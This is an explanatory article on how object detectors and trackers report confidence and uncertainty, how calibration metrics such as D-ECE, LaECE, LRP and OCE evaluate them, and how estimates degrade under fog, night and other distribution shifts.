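# Uncertainty in visual object detection and tracking: how confidence estimates fail when conditions change

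## What do detectors and trackers report about their own certainty?

Object detection finds the objects in an image and names the class of each. Object tracking follows those objects from frame to frame through a video. Driver-assistance systems, self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots use both to identify what is around them and estimate where it is heading. Today's detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of images in which people have drawn a box around every object.

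A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1. The rest of the system relies on this score, so a car may brake for a pedestrian scored 0.9 and ignore one scored 0.2. Engineers usually decide how to use the scores by checking them on images much like the training images. But the same score can correspond to a quite different chance that the detection is correct in fog, at night or in another country.

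### From camera frame to detections

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a detection as a box, a class label and a confidence score. We can see where these come from by following one frame from a car's front camera through Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design whose steps are easy to separate.

The network first turns the image into a coarse grid of learned features. At each grid position it places a set of reference boxes, commonly nine (three sizes in three shapes). For each box it computes a small adjustment and a score for whether the box holds an object of any kind. A grid of 50 by 80 positions gives 36,000 candidate boxes per frame. Most of these cover road or sky, and many of the others are nearly identical. The detector therefore sorts the candidates by score and drops any box that heavily overlaps a higher-scored one, a step called non-maximum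 suppression. A second part of the network then refines each remaining box and computes a score for every class, plus one for "background".

*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) examines a common implementation in which 1,000 candidates reach this point. The detector discards those whose best score is too low, removes duplicates once more, and outputs the rest as its detections.

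Other designs produce the same kind of list in different ways. The original YOLO divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and computes two boxes per cell in a single pass, so it starts from only 98 candidates. DETR always outputs 100 boxes and is trained to label the surplus ones "no object", so duplicates do not have to be removed afterward. By default the user sees one score per box, for the most likely class. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) had to alter the post-processing to extract the scores for the other classes. Most models compute each class score independently, so the scores for one box do not add up to 1.

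A deployed system also needs an operating threshold, the confidence score below which it discards detections. Benchmarks evaluate detectors across all possible thresholds, but *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that whoever deploys a detector has to fix one, such as 0.5.

### Correct, false and missing detections

Evaluators judge a detection by comparing its box with the one a person drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detected box is the same size but 10 pixels too far left. The overlap is 3,000 pixels, the combined area is 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. If the detected box is 20 pixels too far left, the IoU falls to 0.33.

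A detection with the right class counts as a true positive if its IoU passes a limit, often 0.5. Otherwise it is a false positive. An object with no matching detection counts as missed. The box that sat 20 pixels off therefore counts against the detector twice, as a false positive and as a missed pedestrian. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) criticises this all-or-nothing rule because it treats a box that barely passes the limit the same as a nearly perfect one.

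A hypothetical street contains five objects: an oncoming car, a parked car, a pedestrian on a crossing, a cyclist, and a child half hidden behind the parked car. A detector might produce the following output (the numbers are invented).

| Detection | Confidence score | What is really there | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.95 | oncoming car | 0.88 | true positive |
| car | 0.90 | parked car | 0.81 | true positive |
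| pedestrian | 0.72 | pedestrian on the crossing | 0.60 | true positive |
| pedestrian | 0.55 | poster at a bus stop | 0 | false positive |
| cyclist | 0.41 | cyclist | 0.66 | true positive |
| car | 0.20 | reflection in a shop window | 0 | false positive |
| no box | no score | child behind the parked car | none | missed object |

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. At an operating threshold of 0.5, three of the four remaining detections are correct, so precision is 75%. They match three of the five objects, so recall is 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds the detection of the cyclist, and both figures rise to 80%. Lowering it to 0.1 also adds the false detection of the reflection, and precision drops to 67%. Recall stays at 80% because no threshold can recover the child.

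*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) links false positives to phantom braking and missed objects to a failure to react to real hazards. It also shows that timing matters. By its calculation, a car travelling at 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. If the score for a stop sign first clears the threshold at 40 metres, the car can stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one.

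For pedestrians, one could require a threshold at which the detector misses nobody who matters. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) does roughly this, choosing the threshold after training to minimize the number of foreground pedestrians missed on a validation set. It is still unclear how closely a detector can meet the full requirement, and even zero misses on one validation set would not show that the detector misses nobody in other images.

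### What a confidence score means

The 0.72 in the table does not necessarily mean a 72% chance that a pedestrian is there. Training adjusts the network so that candidates on real objects score high and candidates on background score low, which is enough to put them in a good order. The standard accuracy measure, average precision (AP), depends only on that order, because it summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Halving every score a detector produces would leave its AP unchanged. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) observes that AP is highest when the threshold is zero and the detector keeps everything, so AP does not help in picking an operating threshold either.

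Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, trace the problem to how people build detectors. Designers choose network structures and loss functions (the formulas that training minimises) because they work well in practice, with little basis in probability theory. The most common loss compares each score with a target of exactly 0 or 1. True probabilities would minimise this loss on average over unlimited data, but a large network can fit its finite training set very closely, and its scores then drift towards 0 or 1, usually making it overconfident.

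Detectors' scores can also be too low. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) examined 56,630 detections from open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a text prompt describes. The scores were too low for objects in every size group, and they partly reflected how large an object was in the image. A user therefore cannot correct detectors' scores just by lowering them all by the same amount.

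Different detectors' scores are not on a common scale, so a threshold that suits one detector may remove all of another's correct detections. The original YOLO's score combines the probability of the class with the box's expected overlap with the object, while Faster R-CNN's is only a class score. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) found that ATSS, a single-pass detector like YOLO, had no true positives at score thresholds above 0.75.

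Users want calibration, meaning that a detector's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. In an example from Huseljic and colleagues, if a detector outputs "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.8, a pedestrian should be there 80% of the time. Calibration describes many detections taken together, so it does not identify which 20% are wrong. It also differs from accuracy. A detector that scored every detection 0.6 and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for telling good detections from bad.

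### What has no number at all

A confidence score mostly reflects whether an object of the stated class is present, and most detectors give no comparable figure for its location. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* that state-of-the-art detectors output fixed box coordinates without estimating their error. *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (2025) explains that fixed coordinates are mathematically equivalent to a distribution with zero variance, as if every edge of the box were known exactly. An unreported error of a few pixels can matter when a car must calculate whether a cyclist will fit between it and the kerb.

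Missed objects are a harder problem because they have no score that could be corrected afterwards. If a detector misses a child behind a parked car, it draws no box, and its output for that stretch of road is the same as if the road were empty. Riedlinger and colleagues regard this as a major safety gap for automated driving, because planning a path requires some estimate of how likely the path is to be free.

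Researchers also distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If a van hides a pedestrian's legs, the image does not show the pedestrian's lower edge, and more training images would not change that. Distance and poor image quality have similar effects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A detector whose training images contained no trams may give erratic results on its first tram, even in perfect light, and training on more pictures of trams would fix this. An ordinary confidence score does not separate the two. A score of 0.4 could come from a blurred, distant pedestrian, which calls for a better look, or from an unfamiliar vehicle in plain view, which is a reason to distrust the model.

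### From detections to tracks

Most trackers use tracking-by-detection, which *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. In each new frame, the tracker takes the detections that score above a threshold. It predicts where each object it already follows should now be, typically with a Kalman filter (which combines a prediction with a noisy measurement), and then pairs predictions with detections, in the simplest version by box overlap (IoU). Each paired detection updates a track, the sequence of states the tracker assigns to one object over time. A leftover detection can start a new track, often only if it scores above a second, higher threshold and the object is detected again over several frames. A track with no matching detection continues on prediction alone for a while and then ends. A wrong pairing can cause an identity switch,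 in which one object takes over another's identity or receives a new one.

The scores therefore affect which objects get a track. Some trackers, such as ByteTrack, reduce this effect by also pairing low-scored detections with existing tracks, so that an object is not dropped when its score dips. Unlike most detectors, a tracker built on a Kalman filter attaches an estimated error to each position. That estimate depends on the measurement covariance, which is the assumed size and shape of the error in each detected box. If the detector does not supply this error, the tracker's designers have to assume one. Gammelli and colleagues recommend that detectors export both calibrated scores and a position error, because the pairing step works much better with them.

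### When conditions change

Engineers fit and check all of these numbers on some set of data. Data drawn from the same conditions is in-distribution. A difference between that data and what the system sees in use is a distribution shift, and it comes in several kinds:

- Image conditions change with fog, rain, darkness, low sun or motion blur. Across five detectors, tested mostly in simulation, Vassilev and colleagues found that fog and low sun did the most damage.
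- The place changes. Road signs, vehicles and buildings in one city differ from those in another.
- The sensor changes, for example to a camera with another lens or resolution, or to one mounted higher on the vehicle.
- The mix of objects changes. A route past a school has the same classes as a motorway in very different proportions, and precision can change for that reason alone.
- Unknown objects appear, of a class that the detector was not trained to recognise. Huseljic and colleagues imagine a flock of sheep crossing the road in front of a detector trained only on cars and pedestrians.

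After conditions change, a threshold that worked before can accept too many false detections or miss too many real objects. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) used one fixed threshold to test a camera check that confirms obstacles found by radar. Precision was 0.768 in 99 controlled daytime samples but only 0.269 in 92 evening samples, because street lights and reflections triggered false confirmations. Recall was 1.0 in both. The samples were few, and the check was simpler than a full object detector. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a test in which a version of Faster R-CNN was trained on one driving dataset and tested on another, with thresholds tuned on in-distribution data. Its errors were mostly missed objects.

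A low confidence score can keep a car from braking. *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated example in Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines a camera with radar. Except at very low speed with a vehicle close ahead, Openpilot's default rule at the time treated the road as free unless the camera's confidence in a leading vehicle exceeded 50%. In the simulation, a cyclist cut in from the right, 2.9 metres ahead. The radar reading was fairly accurate, at 3.9 metres, but the camera's confidence was only 13.5%, so the system discarded both sensors' readings and the car accelerated into the cyclist. Zhong and colleagues reran such crashes with a rule that always used the most accurate sensor, and counted a crash as a fusion error only if the collision no longer happened. They found more than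 150 fusion errors.

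## How can one tell whether a detector's confidence is right?

A single detection is not enough to tell whether its score was right. If a detector reports a pedestrian with a score of 0.7 and a pedestrian is there, that outcome is also consistent with a score of 0.5 or 0.95. Evaluators run the detector on labelled images, group detections with similar scores, and compare the scores in each group with the fraction of detections that are correct. Several measures summarize this comparison as a single number, but they differ in what counts as correct and which detections they include. Both choices can change which detector looks best.

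### Comparing confidence with precision

The most common measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). The evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, often 10 or 25, and sorts the detections into them by score. Each bin j then has an average confidence and a precision, and D-ECE averages the gap between the two, weighted by the number of detections in the bin:

D-ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |confidenceⱼ − precisionⱼ|

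Here nⱼ is the number of detections in bin j and n is the total. A perfect score is zero. Papers often multiply the result by 100, so a D-ECE of 12.8 means an average gap of 12.8 percentage points.

Suppose a detector reports 100 cars, which fall into two bins:

| Detections | Mean confidence | Precision | Mean IoU of the correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.7 |

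The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The last column plays no part in this. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, proposed the localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) to include the fit of the box. It compares confidence with precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the correct detections:

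LaECE for one class = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |confidenceⱼ − precisionⱼ × IoUⱼ|

The final figure is the average over all classes, so a common class such as cars does not outweigh a rare one. For the 100 cars, the targets are now 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 and 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315. The gaps grow to 0.30 and 0.185, and LaECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.185 = 0.254.

The error more than doubles between the two calculations, even though the detector's output is the same. Under D-ECE, a score should equal the chance that the detection is correct, while under LaECE it should equal that chance scaled down for an imperfect box, so one set of scores usually cannot be right under both. When Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted one detector's scores to reduce D-ECE, it fell from 12.8 to 0.9, but LaECE rose from 13.2 to 16.3.

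LaECE still has an abrupt step at the IoU limit. Kuzucu and colleagues show an image with two detected cars whose boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With a limit of 0.5, the ideal score for the second car is 0, as if the road there were empty. Their variant, LaECE0, sets the limit to zero and compares confidence directly with overlap:

LaECE0 for one class = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |confidenceⱼ − IoUⱼ|

IoUⱼ is now the mean IoU of all detections in the bin, and a detection that touches no object counts as 0. To calculate this mean for the 100 cars, we also need the overlaps of the incorrect detections. If those average 0.2 in the first bin and 0.1 in the second, the bins' mean IoUs are 0.65 and 0.37, and LaECE0 is 0.202.

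Errors inside a bin can cancel out. Two detections scored 0.6 with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.3 have a mean IoU of 0.6, so their LaECE0 is 0. A companion measure, LaACE0, gives each detection its own bin, which makes it the average absolute difference between score and IoU, or 0.3 for this pair. The number of bins can change the result greatly, so a calibration error means little unless one knows how many were used. For Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, Kuzucu and colleagues obtained a LaECE0 of 12.7 with 25 bins, and this rose towards the LaACE0 of 27.1 as they increased the number of bins into the thousands.

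### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows whether the scores are too high or too low, which these figures do not. It has the bins along the horizontal axis and a bar for each, whose height is the observed performance in that bin (precision for D-ECE, precision times IoU for LaECE). If the detector is perfectly calibrated, all the bars end on the diagonal. Bars that end below it mean overconfidence, and bars that end above it mean underconfidence. For the 100 cars, the precision bar at 0.9 reaches only 0.75 and the one at 0.5 reaches 0.45, so the detector is overconfident, mostly in its high-scoring detections, which are the ones that pass any reasonable operating threshold.

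A useful diagram also shows the share of detections in each bin, because a bar based on four detections can miss the diagonal by chance. Oksuz and colleagues plot both the bars and these shares for a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and tested on images from a different dataset. The bars fall below the diagonal, and the detector's LaECE is 43.3%.

Huseljic and colleagues found that detectors often look well calibrated on the top class while their probabilities for the other classes are poor. They trained DETR to find giraffes and elephants and plotted only the highest class probability of each detection. The curve lay close to the diagonal, which indicates good calibration. In one image, however, the detector rated "background" slightly above "giraffe" for a real giraffe, presumably because of a fence. A plot of top probabilities cannot show that the correct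 class was a close second. If a detector gives 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "e-scooter driver", a car needs both probabilities to be right, because pedestrians and e-scooter drivers move at different speeds.

### How the usual comparison misleads

Kuzucu and colleagues examined how researchers compare detectors on both accuracy and calibration. Researchers usually measure accuracy by computing average precision (AP) on the 100 highest-scored detections in each image, but measure calibration error by computing D-ECE only on detections scored above 0.30. The two figures therefore describe different sets of detections, although a deployed detector outputs only one set.

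The fixed threshold of 0.30 also favours some detectors. Among five detectors compared on COCO, the two-stage RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at 0.30 and the best at 0.70. Cal-DETR, a method that adjusts confidence during training, beat a simple correction of the scores after training at 0.30 but did worse at every other threshold tested. A fixed threshold distorts accuracy figures too. With a cut at 0.50, RS R-CNN led the single-pass detector ATSS by about 20 points of AP, mainly because its scores run higher. With a threshold suited to each detector, the two were nearly equal.

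Some researchers average D-ECE over several IoU thresholds, as is common for AP, but this can make the detector's confidence irrelevant to the result. For example, a box with an IoU of 0.60 and a confidence of p is correct at a threshold of 0.50, where its error is 1 − p, and wrong at a threshold of 0.75, where its error is p. The average of the two errors is 0.5 for any p.

Weak baselines were a further problem. Earlier papers trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, for 50 passes through the data, a schedule designed for COCO, whose training set is about 40 times larger. Its D-ECE was 13.8, compared with 8.4 for Cal-DETR. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both for four times as long on larger images, the order reversed, with 2.9 for the ordinary detector and 4.0 for Cal-DETR. The apparent benefit of calibration training came largely from comparing it with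 an undertrained detector. The earlier papers also fitted their after-training corrections on images from another dataset, which put those corrections at a disadvantage.

### Worthless boxes that improve the figure

A detector's raw output contains many low-scoring detections. COCO images contain about seven objects on average, but ATSS returns about 86 detections per image after the usual clean-up. Oksuz and colleagues tested how such detections affect the measures by adding dummy detections to the output of ATSS and Faster R-CNN until each image had 100, then 300, then 500 detections. Each dummy had a random class, a score of 0 and a one-pixel box, so that it could not match anything.

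LaECE fell as the number of dummies grew, but AP did not change. A dummy has a score of 0 and is correct 0% of the time, so it has no calibration error and lowers the average error across all detections. Adding 100 dummies to the 100 cars above would halve D-ECE from 0.11 to 0.055. AP stays the same because wrong detections at the bottom of the list do not affect it. A developer could therefore report better calibration and the same accuracy just by adding useless detections to the output.

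Both Oksuz and colleagues and Kuzucu and colleagues respond by requiring an operating threshold and replacing AP with the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error, which *One Metric to Measure them All* describes in detail. LRP adds up false positives, missed objects and the misfit of the correct boxes, and divides by the total number of cases:

LRP = (false positives + missed objects + Σ (1 − IoU) / (1 − τ)) / (false positives + missed objects + true positives)

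The sum runs over the true positives, and τ is the IoU limit. An LRP of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For the street with five objects described earlier, with τ = 0.5, a confidence threshold of 0.5 gives an LRP of 0.74. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds the cyclist and improves LRP to 0.68. Lowering it to 0.1 also adds the reflection in the shop window, and LRP worsens to 0.73.

Unlike AP, LRP has a best confidence threshold, which can differ between detectors. Oksuz and colleagues found it at around 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, and both thresholds left about six detections per image. LRP's components are also easy to interpret. Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues tested, found 77.3% of objects with 89.9% precision and a mean IoU of 81.2%. After correction, its scores still differed from the true IoU by 19.3 percentage points on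 average. However, LRP uses the scores only to decide which detections to keep. Two detectors that keep the same boxes get the same LRP even if one scores them all 0.99, so LRP has to be used alongside a calibration measure.

### Checking the stated error of a box

Some detectors also estimate how far each edge of a box may be from its true position, usually as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If a detector places the left edge of a pedestrian's box at pixel 400 with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, its 90% interval runs from about 393 to 407. Over many detections, 90% of the true edges should lie inside their 90% intervals, half inside their 50% intervals, and so on. The share of true edges that lie inside their intervals is called coverage.

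The miscalibration area summarizes this in one number, the area between the curve of observed coverage and the diagonal on which observed and stated coverage agree. If intervals at every level contained only four fifths of the true values they should (40% instead of 50%, 72% instead of 90%), the area would be 0.1. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which adds uncertainty measures to the nuScenes driving benchmark, uses it to measure calibration alone. The area doesn't measure accuracy, so a detector whose edges are typically 50 pixels off can score perfectly as long as it states an error of 50 pixels. A detector that attaches the same average error to every box can also do well, although that error would not help a car distinguish good boxes from bad ones.

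Proper scoring rules cover both calibration and sharpness, meaning how narrow the stated distribution is. They reach their best expected value only when the stated distribution equals the true one. Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, compared two of them. For a single edge with stated standard deviation σ, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is, apart from a constant,

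NLL = ½ × (error² / σ² + ln σ²)

The first term is large when the true edge lies far outside the stated range, and the second grows with the width of that range, so a detector that reports high uncertainty for everything still gets a bad score. The energy score is the average distance between the true edge and positions drawn at random from the stated distribution, minus half the average distance between pairs of those positions.

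Suppose the edge is really 10 pixels off. The formulas give these values (lower is better):

| Stated standard deviation | NLL | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 13.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 pixels | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 50 pixels | 3.9 | 12.5 |

Both measures give the best score to the correct value of 10 pixels, but NLL heavily penalises a stated error that is five times too small and only lightly penalises one that is five times too large. The energy score tends to do the opposite. Harakeh and Waslander saw the same pattern when they attached a range of artificial errors to DETR's boxes on COCO. In their experiments, detectors trained with NLL tended to state large errors whether or not the box was good, while training with the energy score gave narrower and better calibrated distributions. NLL is still useful for evaluation because understating the error is more dangerous than overstating it when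 a car passes a cyclist.

Both rules compare a detection with a true box, so one must first match detections to objects. Harakeh and Waslander use IoU to sort detections into true positives, duplicates, badly placed boxes and false positives, and score each group separately. Probability-based detection quality (PDQ) combines class and position uncertainty in a single score. Hess, Petersson and Svensson (2022) object in *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* that PDQ accepts only Gaussian position errors and requires a confidence threshold. Harakeh and Waslander showed that PDQ is also not a proper scoring rule, so developers may be able to raise a detector's PDQ by having it report something other than its best estimate.

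### The objects that nobody counts

Calibration errors are averaged over detections, so they don't count missed objects. For example, on a stretch of road with 100 objects, a detector might report 100 detections in clear weather, all scored 0.9, of which 90 are right. In fog it might report only 50, again all scored 0.9, of which 45 are right. Precision is 90% in both cases and matches the confidence, so D-ECE is zero both times. If the remaining boxes fit as well as before, LaECE and LaECE0 do not change either. None of these measures shows that the detector now misses 55 objects instead of 10, which lowers recall from 90% to 45%.

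In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) raised the operating threshold of Cal-DETR from 0 to 1 on COCO and recorded where each measure was best. AP was best near 0, as usual, but D-ECE and LaECE0 were best near 1, where only a few safe detections remain. An engineer who chose the threshold with the lowest calibration error would therefore get a detector that reports almost nothing.

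LRP does reflect the loss. Ignoring box fit, it would rise from 0.18 in clear weather to 0.57 in fog. Kuzucu and colleagues recommend reporting LRP and a calibration error for the same thresholded detections. This is therefore a workable safeguard, though it leaves the reader with two figures to weigh against each other.

Park and colleagues propose a single measure, the object-level calibration error (OCE), which averages a score over all real objects. To score an object, OCE averages the class probabilities of all retained detections that overlap it sufficiently, then computes the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between those averages and the truth (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). An object with no such detection scores 1. In the example, which has one class and no overlap between false detections and objects, each object found contributes 0.01 and each missed object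 contributes 1. OCE rises from 0.11 in clear weather to 0.55 in fog.

On Cal-DETR, OCE was best at a threshold of about 0.3, and on UP-DETR, another variant, at about 0.5. Park and colleagues also checked that OCE still measures calibration. For each of six detectors, they kept the set of detections that best matched the real objects, then compared OCE with D-ECE and LaECE0 on ordinary photographs, street scenes and similar street scenes with added fog. OCE's correlation with the other two measures ranged from 0.79 to 0.99, though six detectors are a small sample. The OCE calculation excludes detections that overlap no object, so a false pedestrian detection with 0.99 confidence on an empty road would not change the result. OCE therefore needs to be reported with precision or D-ECE.

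Hess and colleagues had earlier proposed a more thorough measure, which treats the whole output for an image as one probability distribution over possible sets of objects. Each detection contributes a probability that its object exists, a distribution over classes and a distribution over positions. A further term allows for objects that no detection accounts for. The measure is the negative log-likelihood of the human-labelled set of objects under this distribution. Because it sums over the plausible ways to pair detections with objects, it needs no IoU limit or operating threshold, and missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes all worsen the same score. Hess and colleagues describe it as the first proper scoring rule for object detection. It is harder to interpret than a gap in percentage points, which may be one reason newer work still reports the older measures. *Query2Uncertainty*,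 for example, uses D-ECE and LaECE, both with 25 bins.

All these measures start from the objects, whereas Riedlinger and colleagues evaluate a model's confidence that a space is empty. They place 50 random test boxes in each image, obtain from the model a probability that each box is free of objects, and compare these probabilities with how often the boxes really are free. On Cityscapes, with test boxes of 1,000 pixels, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet had a calibration error of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Neither detector produces such a probability, so it had to be calculated by multiplying together many scores not meant for this purpose, which yields almost zero nearly everywhere. The high error is therefore probably due more to this calculation than to the detectors' ability to recognize objects. Three versions of a model designed to estimate this probability had errors between 0.07 and 0.11,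 but they were less accurate at ordinary detection, with an AP of 49% to 55% against 59% for Faster R-CNN.

Every measure described so far needs labelled images, which a car driving into fog does not have. Park and colleagues tried to estimate a detector's performance on a given image without labels. They take the average confidence of the retained detections and subtract a multiple of the average confidence of the discarded ones, since the two averages move closer together when the detector is uncertain. Across four DETR variants trained on COCO, the correlation between this estimate and the actual AP of each image was 0.59 to 0.66 on COCO, 0.36 to 0.44 on Cityscapes, and 0.28 to 0.35 on Cityscapes with added fog.

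## How does a detector estimate its uncertainty, and which errors can each method see?

On the road, a detector has to estimate its uncertainty from its own calculations. Some methods use a single pass through the network and take the estimate from either the ordinary scores or an extra output trained for the purpose. Others process the same image several times with slightly different networks and measure how much the results vary. The extra running time ranges from almost none to many times the detector's normal running time, and each method misses errors that another can reveal.

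### Class scores and predicted overlap

The cheapest estimate is the class score itself. Entropy uses the probabilities of all the classes instead of only the highest:

H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy of a detector's class probabilities is zero when one class has a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. If a detector gives 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "e-scooter driver", the entropy is 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69.

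Most current detectors compute each class score independently, so *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) calculates a separate yes-or-no entropy for every class and averages the results. Averaging makes the figures very small. With the 80 classes of COCO, an object that scores 0.5 for one class and almost 0 for the rest has an average entropy of only 0.009, even though 0.5 is the most uncertain score possible for a class.

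Entropy can show that two known classes are hard to tell apart, or that an object may be background. Like the raw score, it does not separate noise from unfamiliarity or describe the error in the box. Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroupEnsemble* that classifying an object and locating it are different tasks. A detector can be nearly certain that a person is standing behind a truck door and still misplace the hidden edges of the box.

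Some detectors therefore add one output per box that estimates the box's IoU with the true box. The network can learn this estimate because the true IoU is available during training. Designers usually multiply the class score by the estimate. A low estimate suggests a poor fit but does not show which edge is wrong.

### A variance for each coordinate

YOLOv3 describes a box by four numbers, two for its centre and one each for its width and height. *Gaussian YOLOv3* (Choi, Chun and colleagues, 2019) changed the last layer to also output a variance for each number, as an estimate of its uncertainty. Researchers call such an output a variance head. The change added 0.04% to the computation and reduced the speed from 43.57 to 43.13 frames per second.

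The training labels contain no variances, because people draw only one box per object. The network has to learn them through its loss. If the true coordinate y follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its probability density is

p(y) = exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)) / √(2πσ²)

Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant gives the NLL, which now serves as the loss:

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

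The network must give the same variance, σ², to all the training examples that look alike to it. If their average squared error is E, their average loss is E / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ². The derivative with respect to σ² is −E / (2σ⁴) + 1 / (2σ²), which is negative when σ² is below E and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error. If the left edges of three similar, distant pedestrians are off by 2, 4 and 6 pixels, the best variance is 18.7, a standard deviation of 4.3 pixels.

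Dividing by the variance also reduces the effect of noisy examples on the predicted position, which is why researchers call this method loss attenuation. For the same error, the gradient of the loss with respect to μ is a hundredth as large when the standard deviation is 10 pixels as when it is 1 pixel.

A variance head mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, and its derivation does not cover images unlike the training data. In fog, the network still computes a variance, but with weights fitted to clear images. If the features of a car in fog resemble those of an easily located car, the predicted variance will be small even if the real error is large. Even in familiar conditions, the variances tend to be too small if the network fits its training boxes more closely than new ones. Ries and colleagues note that raw variances are typically miscalibrated, and use them only to scale intervals that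 conformal prediction then adjusts.

Choi and colleagues multiplied each detection's score by one minus its average uncertainty. On the KITTI driving dataset, at a threshold of 0.5, false positives fell from 1,681 to 985 and true positives rose from 13,575 to 14,560. Lowering scores can remove false positives at a fixed threshold but cannot add true positives, so training with the new loss probably improved the detector too. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so these results give little evidence of how the method performs when conditions change.

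### Why the choice of loss matters

Harakeh and Waslander added variance heads to DETR, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet (a single-pass detector), and trained each with both NLL and the energy score. NLL penalizes understated errors most, which favors wide distributions when a box might be poor. DETR and RetinaNet calculate their box loss on many poor boxes during training, and with NLL their distributions became too wide. Faster R-CNN, which trains mostly on boxes that already fit fairly well, did not have this problem.

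The energy score discourages overly wide distributions more strongly than NLL because its penalty grows in proportion to the excess standard deviation, while NLL's penalty grows only with the logarithm of that excess. On COCO, training with the energy score instead of NLL reduced the calibration error of box distributions from 0.051 to 0.007 for DETR and from 0.024 to 0.006 for RetinaNet, while Faster R-CNN's stayed at 0.005. DETR's AP also rose from 37.1 to 40.0, possibly because the large variances under NLL had weakened the training of its box predictions. However, the wide distributions from NLL described badly placed boxes better.

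Later results are mixed. In *Query2Uncertainty*, the NLL form gave a smaller miscalibration area than the energy score for box centres on nuScenes with a camera detector (0.044 against 0.069), but a larger one with a detector using lidar, or laser scans (0.047 against 0.034).

Harakeh and Waslander also found an example of a variance head failing outside its training range. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN train mostly on boxes with IoUs of 0.5 to 0.9. For boxes with IoUs below 0.5, their estimated uncertainty fell as the boxes got worse. DETR trains on boxes of every quality, and its estimated uncertainty rose steadily with the error.

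Yet variance heads did respond to unfamiliar images. Harakeh and Waslander compared the predicted uncertainty of false positives on COCO, on another dataset with the same classes, and on images with none of those classes. The uncertainty was lowest on COCO and highest on the images with only unknown objects, whichever loss they used. A variance head's output can therefore be a useful warning sign in practice. But the quality of the predicted distributions still got worse under shift, so the larger error estimates may still have been too small.

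### Repeated passes

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but with Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the detector on each image several times, with different units missing each time. In theory, this approximates sampling from the networks that would fit the training data. The outputs should agree where the training data determines the answer, but may differ on an unfamiliar object, so their spread is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

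It misses noise that affects every pass in the same way. Harakeh, Smart and Waslander (2019), in *BayesOD*, therefore add the output of a variance head:

total variance = variance of μ across passes + average σ² across passes

Suppose five passes place the left edge of a car at pixels 398, 398, 400, 401 and 403. Their variance is 3.6. If the variance head predicts an average variance of 16, the total variance is 19.6 and the standard deviation is 4.4 pixels.

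Averaging class scores across passes can hide disagreement between them. If ten passes all give an object a score of 0.5, the average score and its entropy are the same as if five passes gave it 0 and five gave it 1.

A deep ensemble uses several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Its members tend to differ more than dropout passes do, but five networks need about five times as much computation, memory and training as a single network. Both methods can miss errors because their passes or networks all depend on the same training data and can make the same mistake.

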